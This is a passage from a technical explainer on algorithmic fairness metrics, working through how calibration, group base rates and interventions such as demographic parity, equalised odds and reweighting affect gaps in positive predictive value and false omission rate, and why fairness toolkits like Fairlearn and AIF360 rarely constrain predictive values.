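The condition appears common in practice. Camp finds that in ProPublica's data, the ratio of black to white defendants rises across the ten COMPAS scores. The theorem therefore implies that black defendants, who had the higher re-arrest rate, should have both the higher PPV and the higher FOR. They do, in both the original counts and Barenstein's corrected ones. An approximately calibrated score with these two score distributions would produce the small PPV gap that remained in Northpointe's defence.

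Gaebler and Goel looked at a wider range of cases: loan repayment among applicants to an online lender, bar passage among law school applicants, COMPAS scores, and contraband possession among people stopped by police. In each case, they compared black people and Hispanic people separately with white people, and the condition held approximately every time. Their risk estimates are also approximate. For example, they knew repayment outcomes only for applicants who had received loans, and they lacked some of the information the original decision-makers had. Camp's version of the condition is easier to verify because it concerns the scores a model assigns, not people's true risks.

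The condition can fail when the score is much more informative about one group than the other. Baumann and colleagues give an example with two simulated groups of loan applicants, whose base rates are 58% and 60%. The bank gains 7 when a borrower repays and loses 3 when a borrower defaults, so it approves everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The PPV is 65% in the group with the lower base rate and 63% in the group with the higher one, the reverse of the order in Camp's theorem.

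The two score distributions explain why. Both are beta distributions, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The group with the lower base rate follows Beta(1.9, 1.35), which is wider than the other group's Beta(3, 2) and so has relatively more people at both extremes. As scores rise, the ratio of the other group's density to this group's therefore increases until a score of about 0.63 and then declines. The average-score formula gives FORs of about 19% for the group with the lower base rate and 22% for the other. The more spread-out group thus has the higher PPV and the lower FOR, as group C did.

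Another of their simulated populations keeps Beta(3, 2) for one group but gives the other Beta(2, 3), which has the same width but is centred on lower scores. The ratio now rises across the whole range of scores, and the PPVs at the same threshold are 63% and 51%. The group with the higher base rate has the higher PPV, by a much wider margin than before. Gaebler and Goel confirm that two beta distributions with equal variance always satisfy the condition. They take equal variance to mean, roughly, that lenders find it as hard to tell good risks from bad ones in one group as in the other.

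They also illustrate a case where the failure is larger. At a threshold of 50%, the lender approves 50% of red applicants and 38% of blue applicants, but 67% of blue borrowers repay, compared with 62% of red borrowers. If the condition held, the group with the higher approval rate would also have the higher PPV.

### How the gap changes with the threshold

The same score can give groups almost equal PPVs at one threshold and very different ones at another. In the running example, the two gaps move in opposite directions as the threshold rises.

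| Scores flagged | PPV, group A | PPV, group B | FOR, group A | FOR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 38% | none unflagged | none unflagged |
| 0.4 and above | 64% | 56% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 and above | 71% | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.8 only | 80% | 80% | 47% | 33% |

When the threshold is low enough to flag everyone, each group's PPV equals its base rate, so the PPV gap equals the difference in base rates. As the threshold rises, the flagged people in both groups have scores closer to the top of the scale, which leaves less room for their average scores, and therefore the PPVs, to differ. More of each group also goes unflagged, so the FORs approach the base rates and move apart.

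The PPV gap doesn't always shrink steadily as the threshold rises. Suppose that half of each of two groups scores 0.2. In one group, another 10% score 0.6 and 40% score 0.8, while in the other, 40% score 0.6 and 10% score 0.8. The base rates are 48% and 42%, a difference of six points. A threshold of 0.5 removes the half in which the groups are identical and leaves PPVs of 76% and 64%, a difference of 12 points.

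In 2022, Baumann and colleagues observed both effects in real data. They trained their own model on ProPublica's records to predict reoffending, and compared white defendants, whose base rate was 40%, with all other defendants, whose base rate was 49%. For each of three views of how bad each kind of mistake is, they set one threshold for everyone, without any fairness constraint.

| Priority | Threshold | PPV, white | PPV, non-white | FOR, white | FOR, non-white |
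|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes weighted equally | 0.50 | 65% | 68% | 30% | 34% |
| Avoid detaining people who would not reoffend | 0.85 | 92% | 92% | 38% | 46% |
| Avoid releasing people who would reoffend | 0.15 | 42% | 50% | 11% | 11% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the PPVs are equal to the nearest percentage point. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to the two groups' similar score distributions above that point. The PPVs also can't differ by more than 15 points, because each is an average of scores between 0.85 and 1. At 0.15, the rule flags most people, so the PPVs are close to the base rates and differ by almost as much as the base rates do. The FORs follow the opposite pattern, and none of the three thresholds comes close to equalising both measures.

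The size of the gap also depends on the score. Benger and Ligett reported in 2026 that the most accurate rule for FICO credit scores leaves the PPVs of white and black borrowers 12 points apart, compared with three points in the COMPAS data at a threshold of 0.5.

An audit that finds equal PPVs has therefore tested the model at only one threshold. Baumann and colleagues make this point against Northpointe, which had treated similar predictive values as evidence that COMPAS itself was fair. A court that used the model in the table with a threshold of 0.85 could report PPV parity. If the court later decided that releasing a future offender was the worse mistake and lowered the threshold to 0.15, the PPV gap would be eight points, although no one's score had changed.

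## What equalising selection rates or error rates does to predictive values

A group's PPV depends on its base rate and on the rule's true and false positive rates in that group. If an intervention equalises the true and false positive rates across groups, nothing offsets the difference in their base rates, so their PPVs also differ. Equalising selection rates has a similar effect.

### The odds identity

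The relation is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance of having the outcome divided by the chance of not having it. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5. In a group with base rate *p*, the rule correctly flags a share *p* × TPR of the members and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds of the outcome among flagged people:

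PPV/(1 − PPV) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × TPR/FPR.

In the running example, group A's base-rate odds are 1.5. At the single threshold of 0.5, its true positive rate is 83% and its false positive rate is 50%, a ratio of 1.67. Multiplying the base-rate odds by this ratio gives PPV odds of 2.5, or a PPV of 71.4%. Group B's base-rate odds are 0.61, and its true and false positive rates are 53% and 16%, a ratio of 3.26. Its PPV odds are therefore 2.0, or a PPV of 66.7%. Group A's base-rate odds are 2.4 times group B's, but the unequal error rates offset most of this difference, so its PPV odds are only 1.25 times as high.

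Equalised odds removes that offset. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the last factor is the same too, and the groups' PPV odds must differ by exactly the ratio of their base-rate odds. The same holds for the FOR, because

FOR/(1 − FOR) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR).

The classifier in *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* is an extreme case. Its error rates are the same in both groups, but its PPVs are 95% and 56%. The base-rate odds are 4 and 0.25, and the PPV odds are 20 and 1.25, so the groups differ by a factor of 16 on both measures.

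In ProPublica's original COMPAS counts, black defendants' base-rate odds were 1.63 times those of white defendants. The ratio of TPR to FPR was 1.6 for black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, which kept the PPVs close. If the tool had equal error rates for both groups and the same 59% PPV for white defendants, its PPV for black defendants would have been 70% instead of 63%.

The identity fixes the ratio of the odds, but the gap between the PPVs in percentage points shrinks as the rule becomes more accurate. If both groups in the running example had a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, their PPVs would be 98.7% and 96.8%.

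### Two impossibility theorems

Chouldechova writes the identity as a formula for the false positive rate and starts from equal PPVs. If base rates differ, a rule with equal PPVs cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The only useful exception is a rule that never flags anyone without the outcome, which makes both PPVs 100% even if the rule misses many people who have the outcome. Equalising the FORs as well requires the rule to miss nobody, so full predictive value parity and equalised odds are compatible only if predictions are perfect or base rates are equal.

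The theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* applies to scores rather than decisions. Its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

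The proof uses the fact that a calibrated score's average in a group equals the group's base rate *p*. If *y* is the average score of people with the outcome and *x* is the average score of people without it, then *p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*. On a graph of *y* against *x*, this is a straight line whose slope depends on *p*. Lines for two different base rates meet only where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the running example, *y* is 0.67 and *x* is 0.50 in group A, while *y* is 0.49 and *x* is 0.31 in group B.

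This theorem is about average scores, so a decision-maker can still use a calibrated score to make decisions with equal error rates across groups. The identity shows that the predictive values will then be unequal.

Approximate equality can be possible where exact equality is not, depending on the data and on how large a difference is allowed. *Inherent Trade-Offs* also proves that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) limited the differences between groups in selection rates, error rates and PPVs, and found rules that stayed within all the limits on COMPAS data and American census income data.

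### The running example under three constraints

The table compares the single threshold with three constrained rules for the running example. The last is the most accurate of the rules that satisfy equalised odds, counting false positives and false negatives equally.

| Rule | Selected, A / B | PPV, A / B | PPV gap (points) | FOR, A / B | FOR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 70% / 30% | 71.4% / 66.7% | 4.8 | 33.3% / 25.7% | 7.6 |
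| Demographic parity, 50% selected | 50% / 50% | 76.0% / 56.0% | 20.0 | 44.0% / 20.0% | 24.0 |
| Equal opportunity, TPR of 73.7% | 60% / 50% | 73.3% / 56.0% | 17.3 | 39.8% / 20.0% | 19.8 |
| Equalised odds, TPR of 53.3%, FPR of 20% | 40% / 33% | 80.0% / 62.0% | 18.0 | 46.7% / 26.3% | 20.3 |

To select half of each group, the decision-maker has to be stricter with group A and more lenient with group B. In group A she flags everyone who scores 0.8 and a random third of those who score 0.6. The people she drops had the lowest scores among those flagged, so the average score of the rest rises. In group B she flags everyone who scores 0.4 or more, which adds people with lower scores and reduces the average. Group A already had the higher PPV, so both changes widen the gap.

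The FORs move apart for the same reason. Group A's unflagged members now include people who score 0.6, and group B's no longer include anyone who scores 0.4.

Equal opportunity, which equalises true positive rates, also means a stricter rule for group A and a more lenient one for group B. At the single threshold the rates are 83% for group A and 53% for group B, and equalising them moves both to 73.7%.

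Camp's theorem applies when one group is more heavily represented at higher scores. Under that condition, raising the threshold for the group with the higher base rate and lowering it for the other widens the gaps between the groups in both positive and negative predictive value.

When the condition fails, the effect can reverse. In Gaebler and Goel's example, the lender approved red applicants more often than blue applicants, but red borrowers had the lower repayment rate. Equalising the approval rates would mean raising the threshold for red applicants and lowering it for blue applicants, which would at first narrow the gap in repayment rates.

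Under demographic parity, the base rates also determine how large the two gaps must be in combination. Benger and Ligett's identity, which writes the base rate as an average of the PPV and the FOR weighted by the selection rate, applies to each group. If both groups have the same selection rate *m*, subtracting one equation from the other gives

difference in base rates = *m* × PPV gap + (1 − *m*) × FOR gap.

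At a selection rate of 50%, the average of the 20-point and 24-point gaps is 22 points, the difference in base rates. A decision-maker can move this difference from one gap to the other but cannot remove it. If she selects only 10% of each group, everyone she selects scores 0.8 and both PPVs are 80%, but the FORs are 57.8% and 33.3%, a gap of 24.4 points. An auditor who checked only the PPVs would consider this a success.

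### What common interventions change

Interventions act on the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. All three can move the groups' thresholds apart.

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence, so that the outcome is equally common in every group in the weighted data. Each example's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and outcome would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, traces the method to Kamiran and Calders.

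In the running example, the overall base rate is 49%. Members of group A with the outcome get a weight of 0.49/0.60 = 0.82, and those without it get 0.51/0.40 = 1.28. The corresponding weights in group B are 1.29 and 0.82. A model that can distinguish the groups and fits the weighted data exactly will multiply the odds implied by every score by 0.64 in group A and by 1.57 in group B.

A member of group A with a 60% chance of the outcome then gets a score of 0.49, while a member of group B with a 40% chance gets 0.51. The threshold is still 0.5, but it now flags only people with an 80% chance in group A and everyone with at least a 40% chance in group B. The PPVs are 80% in group A and 56% in group B. A model less able to infer group membership would shift its scores less.

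Training penalties change the scores more directly. The developer adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises, usually written as loss + λ*R*, where *R* measures a disparity between groups and λ sets its weight. For demographic parity, *R* is the difference between the groups' score distributions, and for equalised odds it is that difference among people with the same outcome. Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula for *R* with a second model, trained to predict a person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second predicts correctly.

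A demographic parity penalty that fully succeeds gives both groups the same score distribution, and so the same average score. If the groups' base rates differ, that average cannot equal both of them, so the scores are miscalibrated for at least one group.

Post-processing does not change the scores. The method from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* chooses a separate threshold for each group and, where no pair of thresholds gives the required rates, decides some cases at random. To reach equalised odds in the running example, the decision-maker flags everyone in group A who scores 0.8. Group B's scores allow a better combination of error rates than this rule achieves, so the decision-maker has to add mistakes in group B to match group A's error rates. One way is to flag everyone in group B who scores 0.8, 94% of those who score 0.6 and about 6% of those who score 0.4 or 0.2.

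The randomness also matters in practice. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a version of this method in the software library Fairlearn, and at first got different results from otherwise identical runs because the tool chooses between thresholds at random.

Post-processing can also change PPVs without changing the calibration error, so a calibration check is not enough. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit of clinical risk models in which threshold optimisation reduced the error-rate gap in all 48 runs. In a diabetes risk model compared by type of insurance, the gap fell from 0.56 to 0.24, while the calibration error stayed at 0.055. The method changed only the thresholds, not the scores, so the calibration error could not have changed even if the PPVs did.

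### Keeping calibration while equalising one error measure

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* how much of equalised odds can be achieved while scores stay calibrated within groups. They measured errors on the scores themselves, defining the generalised false positive rate as the average score of people without the outcome and the generalised false negative rate as one minus the average score of people with it. A developer may equalise one of these rates, or one weighted combination of the two.

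The method leaves the group with the higher error as it is and makes the other group's scores worse. For a random fraction of the better-served group, it replaces the person's score with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration, because people picked at random have the outcome at the base rate. The required fraction is

α = (error of the worse-served group − error of the better-served group) / (error if everyone in the better-served group received the base rate − error of the better-served group).

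For example, groups C and D from the previous section both have a base rate of 50%, but their generalised false negative rates are 35.2% and 44.8%. Group C's rate would be 50% if everyone in it scored 0.5, so the method replaces 9.6/14.8, or about 65%, of group C's scores with 0.5 to raise its rate to 44.8%.

The score remains perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 flags everyone whose score the method replaced, and group C's PPV falls from 76% to 56%. Group D's PPV stays at 64%, so the gap narrows from 12 points to 8, and group D now has the higher PPV. The FORs remain at 24% and 36%. If the threshold were slightly above 0.5, the replaced scores would fall below it and raise group C's FOR instead.

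Sometimes even giving everyone in a group its base rate as a score doesn't equalise the error rates. In the running example, group B's generalised false negative rate is 51%. Group A's is 33%, and giving everyone in group A the base rate would raise it only to 40%. The generalised false positive rates can't be equalised this way either, because group A's is 50% and group B's cannot exceed 38%.

Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle when they tried to equalise false positive rates between black and white defendants on COMPAS. On an income dataset, equalising false negative rates between men and women widened the gap in false positive rates. Only a heart disease dataset needed little change, because the weighted errors for middle-aged and older patients were already similar. They also prove that, if the original scores cannot be improved, no other calibrated method achieves the chosen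 equality with fewer errors. They were uneasy about the result because the method withholds information about people chosen at random.

### What experiments have measured

In the largest early test of training penalties, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks to predict patient outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. They used three American databases, the largest with about eight million admissions. They applied six penalties, each at ten strengths, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute.

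Without a fairness penalty, the models were close to calibrated in every group. For readmission at Stanford's hospitals, the average calibration error was below one percentage point in each racial group. Increasing the penalties for violating equalised odds or equal opportunity generally worsened calibration within groups. Demographic parity penalties often had little effect on calibration, but in some cases worsened it as much.

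Both types of intervention sometimes made the same score mean different things in different groups. Large changes were concentrated in a few groups. Pfohl and colleagues did not measure PPVs, so their results concern the scores, not the decisions a hospital would base on them.

Newer evaluations also often omit positive predictive values (PPVs). *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) offers twelve interventions in one toolkit and evaluates them by accuracy, calibration error, selection rates and error rates, but not PPVs. Narla's eight evaluations use gaps in selection and error rates.

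Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured predictive values in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They altered a model's internal representation of people's data so that its distribution was the same in both groups, either overall, which aims at demographic parity, or among people with the same outcome, which aims at equalised odds. The table gives the gaps between groups in percentage points for three of their datasets. The FOR gaps are taken from the equivalent gaps in negative predictive value.

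| Dataset | PPV gap: no intervention | PPV gap: demographic parity | PPV gap: equalised odds | FOR gap: no intervention | FOR gap: demographic parity | FOR gap: equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18 | 49 | 40 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Dutch | 27 | 63 | 34 | 28 | 21 | 27 |
| Communities and Crime | 50 | 71 | 53 | 30 | 31 | 37 |

The PPV gap grew in every case. On the Adult data, the difference between the groups' calibration errors also rose, from 2 points to 23 under demographic parity and to 15 under equalised odds. On a fourth dataset, which covers credit in Taiwan, demographic parity widened the PPV gap from 19 points to 28.

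The smaller increases under equalised odds have different explanations. The Dutch model's error rates were only 5 points apart at the start, so there was little to equalise and the PPV gap was already large. On Communities and Crime, the error-rate gap rose from 20 points to 28 after the intervention, so that row is weak evidence about equalised odds. Parikh and colleagues also used versions of the datasets in which they had deliberately increased the difference in base rates, so the direction of these changes is a better guide to practice than their size.

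The FOR gap narrowed under demographic parity on the Adult, Dutch and Taiwanese data. This fits the equation for equal selection rates, which fixes only the weighted average of the PPV and FOR gaps. When the PPV gap accounts for most of the difference in base rates, the FOR gap is small.

The evidence for reweighting is indirect. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared selection rates and true positive rates between groups before and after mitigation, but not PPVs. A group's PPV equals its base rate times its true positive rate, divided by its selection rate, so their figures are enough to calculate how the PPVs changed. In the Adult data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have the outcome, an income above $50,000.

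Before mitigation, a logistic regression model selected women at 0.32 times the rate of men, and the two groups' positive predictive values (PPVs) were nearly equal. Reweighting raised that ratio to 0.63 but left women's PPV about 26% below men's. In two other kinds of model, reweighting moved women's PPV from about equal to men's to roughly 20% below. Preferential resampling, which duplicates or discards training examples near the decision boundary, came much closer to equal selection rates but left women's PPV 37% to 43% below men's.

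### When an intervention narrows the PPV gap

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six interventions on a model that predicts whether students at an Ontario college will complete their programme. They evaluated the model on 42,138 student records. A positive decision is a prediction of success, and advisers would contact the students who are not predicted to succeed. The PPV is the share of students predicted to succeed who do, and the FOR is the share of students on the advisers' list who would have succeeded. The table gives both values for domestic and international students, calculated from the published selection and error rates.

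| Intervention | Predicted to succeed, domestic / international | PPV, domestic / international | FOR, domestic / international |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 92% | 80% / 90% | 21% / 19% |
| Group-specific thresholds aimed at 50% | 47% / 44% | 88% / 97% | 46% / 75% |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | 76% / 96% | 80% / 87% | 21% / 19% |

The group-specific thresholds brought the selection rates close together, but the PPV gap narrowed only slightly, from 10 points to 9. Fewer than half the students in each group were now predicted to succeed, and all of them had high scores, so the groups' PPVs could not differ much. The difference in base rates showed up instead among the students on the advisers' list, where the FOR gap grew from 2 points to 29. Three-quarters of the international students on the list would have succeeded anyway, compared with fewer than half of the domestic students.

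Bias mitigation narrowed the PPV gap further, to 7 points, because of a mistake in how the researchers implemented it. Their version treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged, so it changed more of these students' predictions to success, although the model already predicted success for them more often. The gap in selection rates grew from 16 points to 20, and the share of unsuccessful international students whom the model wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%. The PPVs moved closer together because the intervention relaxed the standard for the group with the higher PPV, the opposite of what demographic parity would have required.

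## Why fairness software seldom constrains predictive values

Fairness toolkits offer many ways to equalise selection rates and error rates, but very few to equalise PPVs or FORs. The reason is partly mathematical, although researchers have found ways around the difficulty.

### What the toolkits can enforce

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) identifies Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) as the two most popular toolkits that work with standard machine-learning software. Fairlearn's threshold optimiser accepts seven constraint names, but several are equivalent; for example, equal true positive rates imply equal false negative rates. The seven names amount to four conditions: equal selection rates, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equalised odds. Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, a list of the library's algorithms, also includes equal overall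 error rates and a cap on each group's average loss.

AIF360 has a similar range of constraints. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), AIF360's grid search method covers the same four conditions as Fairlearn's threshold optimiser. Error-parity, a smaller toolkit documented in socialfoundations' *Constraints*, also covers these four. The main exception in AIF360 is MetaFairClassifier, which by default constrains the ratio between groups' false discovery rates (one minus the PPV). Lale, a library that wraps AIF360's methods, has the same default.

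| Software | What it can constrain | PPV or FOR |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection rates, true and false positive rates, overall error rates, group loss | Reports PPV but can't constrain it |
| AIF360, grid search | Selection rates, true and false positive rates | Not constrained |
| AIF360, MetaFairClassifier | Selection rates or false discovery rates | Constrains PPV |
| error-parity | Selection rates, true and false positive rates | Not constrained |
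| OxonFair | Any measure calculated from true and false positives and negatives | Constrains either or both |

Measuring predictive values is much more common than constraining them. An example in Fairlearn's *Assessment* calculates each group's precision, another name for PPV. Oracle includes false discovery rates and false omission rates in its list of fairness metrics.

Research on mitigation methods appears similarly lopsided. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys that describe more than 300 intervention algorithms, covering all definitions of fairness. Benger and Ligett name only five earlier studies that try to equalise predictive values in decisions, although they give these as examples, not as a full count.

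### A denominator that depends on the rule

Suppose the score is calibrated within groups. Let *w*(*s*) be the share of a group's members who score *s*, *r*(*s*) the share of those members whom the rule flags, and *p* the group's base rate. Then

selection rate = Σ *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*),

true positive rate = Σ *s* *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*) / *p*,

PPV = Σ *s* *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*) / Σ *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*).

The decision-maker controls only *r*. The selection rate and the true positive rate are linear in *r*, because each is a sum of the values *r*(*s*) with fixed weights. The PPV is a ratio of two such sums, and changing *r* changes both.

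As a result, the effect of flagging one more person on the PPV depends on how many people the rule already flags. If a rule flags 10 people and 6 have the outcome, adding another person with the outcome raises the PPV from 60% to 63.6%. If it flags 100 people and 60 have the outcome, the same addition raises the PPV only to 60.4%. In a group of 1,000, either addition raises the selection rate by 0.1 percentage points.

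Mixing two rules causes a related problem. In the running example, a strict rule that flags only people who score 0.8 has a PPV of 80% in both groups. A more lenient rule flags everyone in group A. In group B, it flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more and half of those who score 0.4. This rule has a PPV of 60% in both groups. Suppose the decision-maker tosses a coin for each person to choose which rule to apply.

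| | Group A selected | Group B selected | PPV, group A | PPV, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 40% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Lenient rule | 100% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Coin toss between them | 70% | 25% | 65.7% | 64.0% |

The mixture's selection rates are simple averages of the two rules' rates, but its PPVs are weighted by how many people each rule flags. The lenient rule flags 2.5 times as many people as the strict one in group A and four times as many in group B, so it has more influence on group B's PPV than on group A's. The mixture therefore violates PPV parity even though both rules satisfy it. This means the set of rules with equal PPVs is not convex, and many standard optimisation methods require a convex set.

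### Why the reductions method excludes PPV parity

Fairlearn and AIF360 both include the method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems. Each fairness constraint has a penalty, which starts low. The algorithm trains a classifier, checks which constraints it violates, raises the penalties for those constraints and trains again with the new penalties included in the training loss for each decision. If the classifier flags too many members of group A, for example, the next round adds the same amount to the loss for flagging each of them. The final decision rule picks at random among the trained classifiers.

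Both parts of this procedure rely on linearity. The algorithm must be able to convert a price into a fixed cost for each person, and the final mixture's fairness measures must be the averages of those of its classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore allow only constraints on averages of the form

E[*g*(*X*, *A*, *Y*, *h*(*X*)) | *E*],

where *h* is the classifier, *X* is a person's recorded characteristics and *g* is a function chosen to suit the constraint. *E* is the event that defines whom to average over, and it may not depend on *h*. For the true positive rate, *E* is "belongs to group A and has the outcome". For the PPV it would have to be "belongs to group A and is flagged", which depends on *h*. They name predictive parity and calibration as two definitions that their method cannot express for this reason.

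Later methods have kept the same restriction. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reductions method to decisions with more than two possible results, but still uses linear constraints. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) describes the same obstacle in a method for data with unreliable group labels. That method adjusts each constraint's tolerance before training, and it is unclear how to calculate the adjustment when the fairness measure depends on the classifier's predictions.

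Zeng and colleagues warn that a training penalty on PPV gaps is highly non-convex in the model's parameters, so training may get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. They adjusted thresholds after training instead.

Penalties on selection rates and error rates can have the same problem, which weakens this explanation. Researchers used several earlier methods for demographic parity and equalised odds even though, as Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, these methods also led to non-convex problems and came without guarantees.

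### Fixing the target value

Celis and colleagues avoid the ratio by fixing limits on the PPV in advance. Requiring a group's PPV to be at least *l* means requiring that

Σ *s* *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*) ≥ *l* × Σ *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*), or Σ (*s* − *l*) *w*(*s*) *r*(*s*) ≥ 0.

This is linear in *r*. If *l* is 0.7, each flagged person who scores 0.8 adds 0.1 to the total, and each one who scores 0.6 subtracts 0.1, regardless of how many others the rule flags. A fixed minimum PPV also fits the form Agarwal and colleagues require, with *g* = (*Y* − *l*) × *h*(*X*) averaged over the whole group. The difficulty arises only when the groups' PPVs must be equal but nobody has chosen their common value in advance.

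Celis and colleagues require the lowest group positive predictive value (PPV) to be at least a fraction τ of the highest. Their algorithm divides the possible PPVs into overlapping ranges. For each range, it finds the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's PPV within that range, and it returns the best of these classifiers. With τ at 0.8 and a step size ε of 0.01, it solves 80 problems, one of which requires every group's PPV to be between 64% and 81.25%. The same approach works for false omission rates (FORs) and for several constraints at once, although the number of problems multiplies with each constraint.

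If the developer knows everyone's true probabilities, the resulting classifier makes no more errors than the best one that satisfies the ratio exactly, and its lowest group PPV is at least τ times the highest, minus ε. In practice the developer must estimate the probabilities from data, which weakens both guarantees. The bound on the lowest PPV falls by a further κ, defined as twice the largest error in any group's estimated PPV for any possible classifier. κ can be large because some possible classifiers flag very few people, which makes their PPVs hard to estimate.

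The version in AIF360 sets τ to 0.8 by default and applies it to false discovery rates. In the running example, the single threshold of 0.5 gives false discovery rates of 28.6% and 33.3%, a ratio of 0.86. The existing decisions already pass, so the default setting could leave the PPV gap of almost five points unchanged. The same setting is much stricter when PPVs are high. PPVs of 98% and 96% would fail because the false discovery rates are 2% and 4%, a ratio of 0.5.

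### Searching over thresholds

OxonFair, by Delaney and colleagues, more simply gives each group its own threshold, tries a large grid of threshold combinations, and calculates the chosen fairness measure for each one. The PPV's non-linearity doesn't matter because the software only has to calculate the PPV, not optimise a formula for it. To save time, the software sorts each group's members by score and keeps running totals of members with and without the outcome, which give the number of true and false positives at every threshold.

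The running example has so few scores that the whole search fits in a small table, which shows the PPV gap, in percentage points, for each combination of thresholds.

| | B: flag all | B: 0.4 and above | B: 0.6 and above | B: 0.8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flag all | 22.0 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| A: 0.4 and above | 26.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| A: 0.6 and above | 33.4 | 15.4 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| A: 0.8 only | 42.0 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |

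If the developer allows a gap of up to 2.5 points between the groups' predictive values, two combinations of thresholds qualify. The more accurate one flags people in group A who score at least 0.4 and people in group B who score at least 0.6. If she requires exact equality, only people who score 0.8 are flagged.

The search finds the best combination of thresholds on its grid, but only for the data used to choose them. If no combination satisfies the constraint, OxonFair returns the closest one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. On census income data, with a constraint on selection rates, the search took 0.8 seconds for four groups and 43 seconds for five, while Fairlearn's reductions method took 28 and 47 seconds.

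Gaps between groups that are small in the training data can be larger for new people. In a test on COMPAS data, Delaney and colleagues used estimates of each person's race to set thresholds for three racial groups, so that each gap was below 2.5 points in the training data. Their fairness measures came from Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which calls the PPV "acceptance rate" and the negative predictive value "rejection rate". On the test data, the average PPV gap fell only from 7.0 points to 6.7, and the gap in negative predictive value stayed at 5.0. The gap in selection rates also missed the target, falling from 14.9 points to 9.7. Non-linearity can't explain that failure, which Delaney and colleagues attribute to the size of the smallest group, which had only 350 people in the test data.

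### Assumptions and incentives

Workable methods have existed since 2018, so mathematical difficulty alone doesn't explain why the major toolkits offer so little support for constraining predictive values. One possible reason is that developers assume ordinary training already provides predictive parity. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) proved that training without a fairness constraint often produces scores close to calibrated within groups. But applying a threshold to those scores can still give the groups different PPVs.

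The terminology makes it easy to confuse calibration with equal PPVs. Hsu and colleagues recommend calibrating the model as a straightforward way to achieve predictive parity, but they use that term to mean equal outcome frequencies at each score, not equal PPVs. The evidence that this confusion has influenced the toolkits is circumstantial. Agarwal and colleagues, whose method the two largest toolkits use, give only the mathematical reason for excluding predictive parity.

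PPV parity may also have fewer advocates because it can make decisions harsher for the group that is already worse off. If the running example is about loans, the lender would have to refuse five in eight of the group B applicants who score 0.6 to raise group B's PPV to group A's 71.4%. Group B's approval rate would fall from 30% to 17.5%, while group A's stayed at 70%. The lender could instead approve more of group A, but this would also widen the gap in approval rates. Someone who objects to unequal approval rates is unlikely to ask for either change.

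Zeng and colleagues have a different reservation. Their algorithm first checks whether every group's PPV at the ordinary threshold is at least as high as the highest group base rate. If not, they recommend another fairness measure, because the most accurate rule with equal PPVs might then reject the best-qualified members of a highly qualified group.

Other researchers find PPV parity easy to defend. Hsu and colleagues argue that predictive parity, as they define it, does not explicitly harm or benefit any group. Celis and colleagues give examples where people object to the unequal PPVs themselves, such as police stops that find weapons less often in one racial group than in another.

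Habit probably matters too. Although OxonFair can constrain predictive values, Delaney and colleagues mostly tested it on demographic parity and equal opportunity. They explain that they wanted to compete with existing methods on what those methods do best, and did not necessarily consider these two measures the right ones.

### Which outcomes a decision-maker can see

In lending, PPV parity is in one respect easier to work with than equal error rates, because lenders learn whether their borrowers repay but not whether the people they refused would have. Zeng and colleagues point out that this makes error-rate criteria hard to check.

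| Measure | Whose outcomes the decision-maker needs |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Nobody's |
| PPV | Flagged people |
| FOR | Unflagged people |
| True and false positive rates | Everyone |

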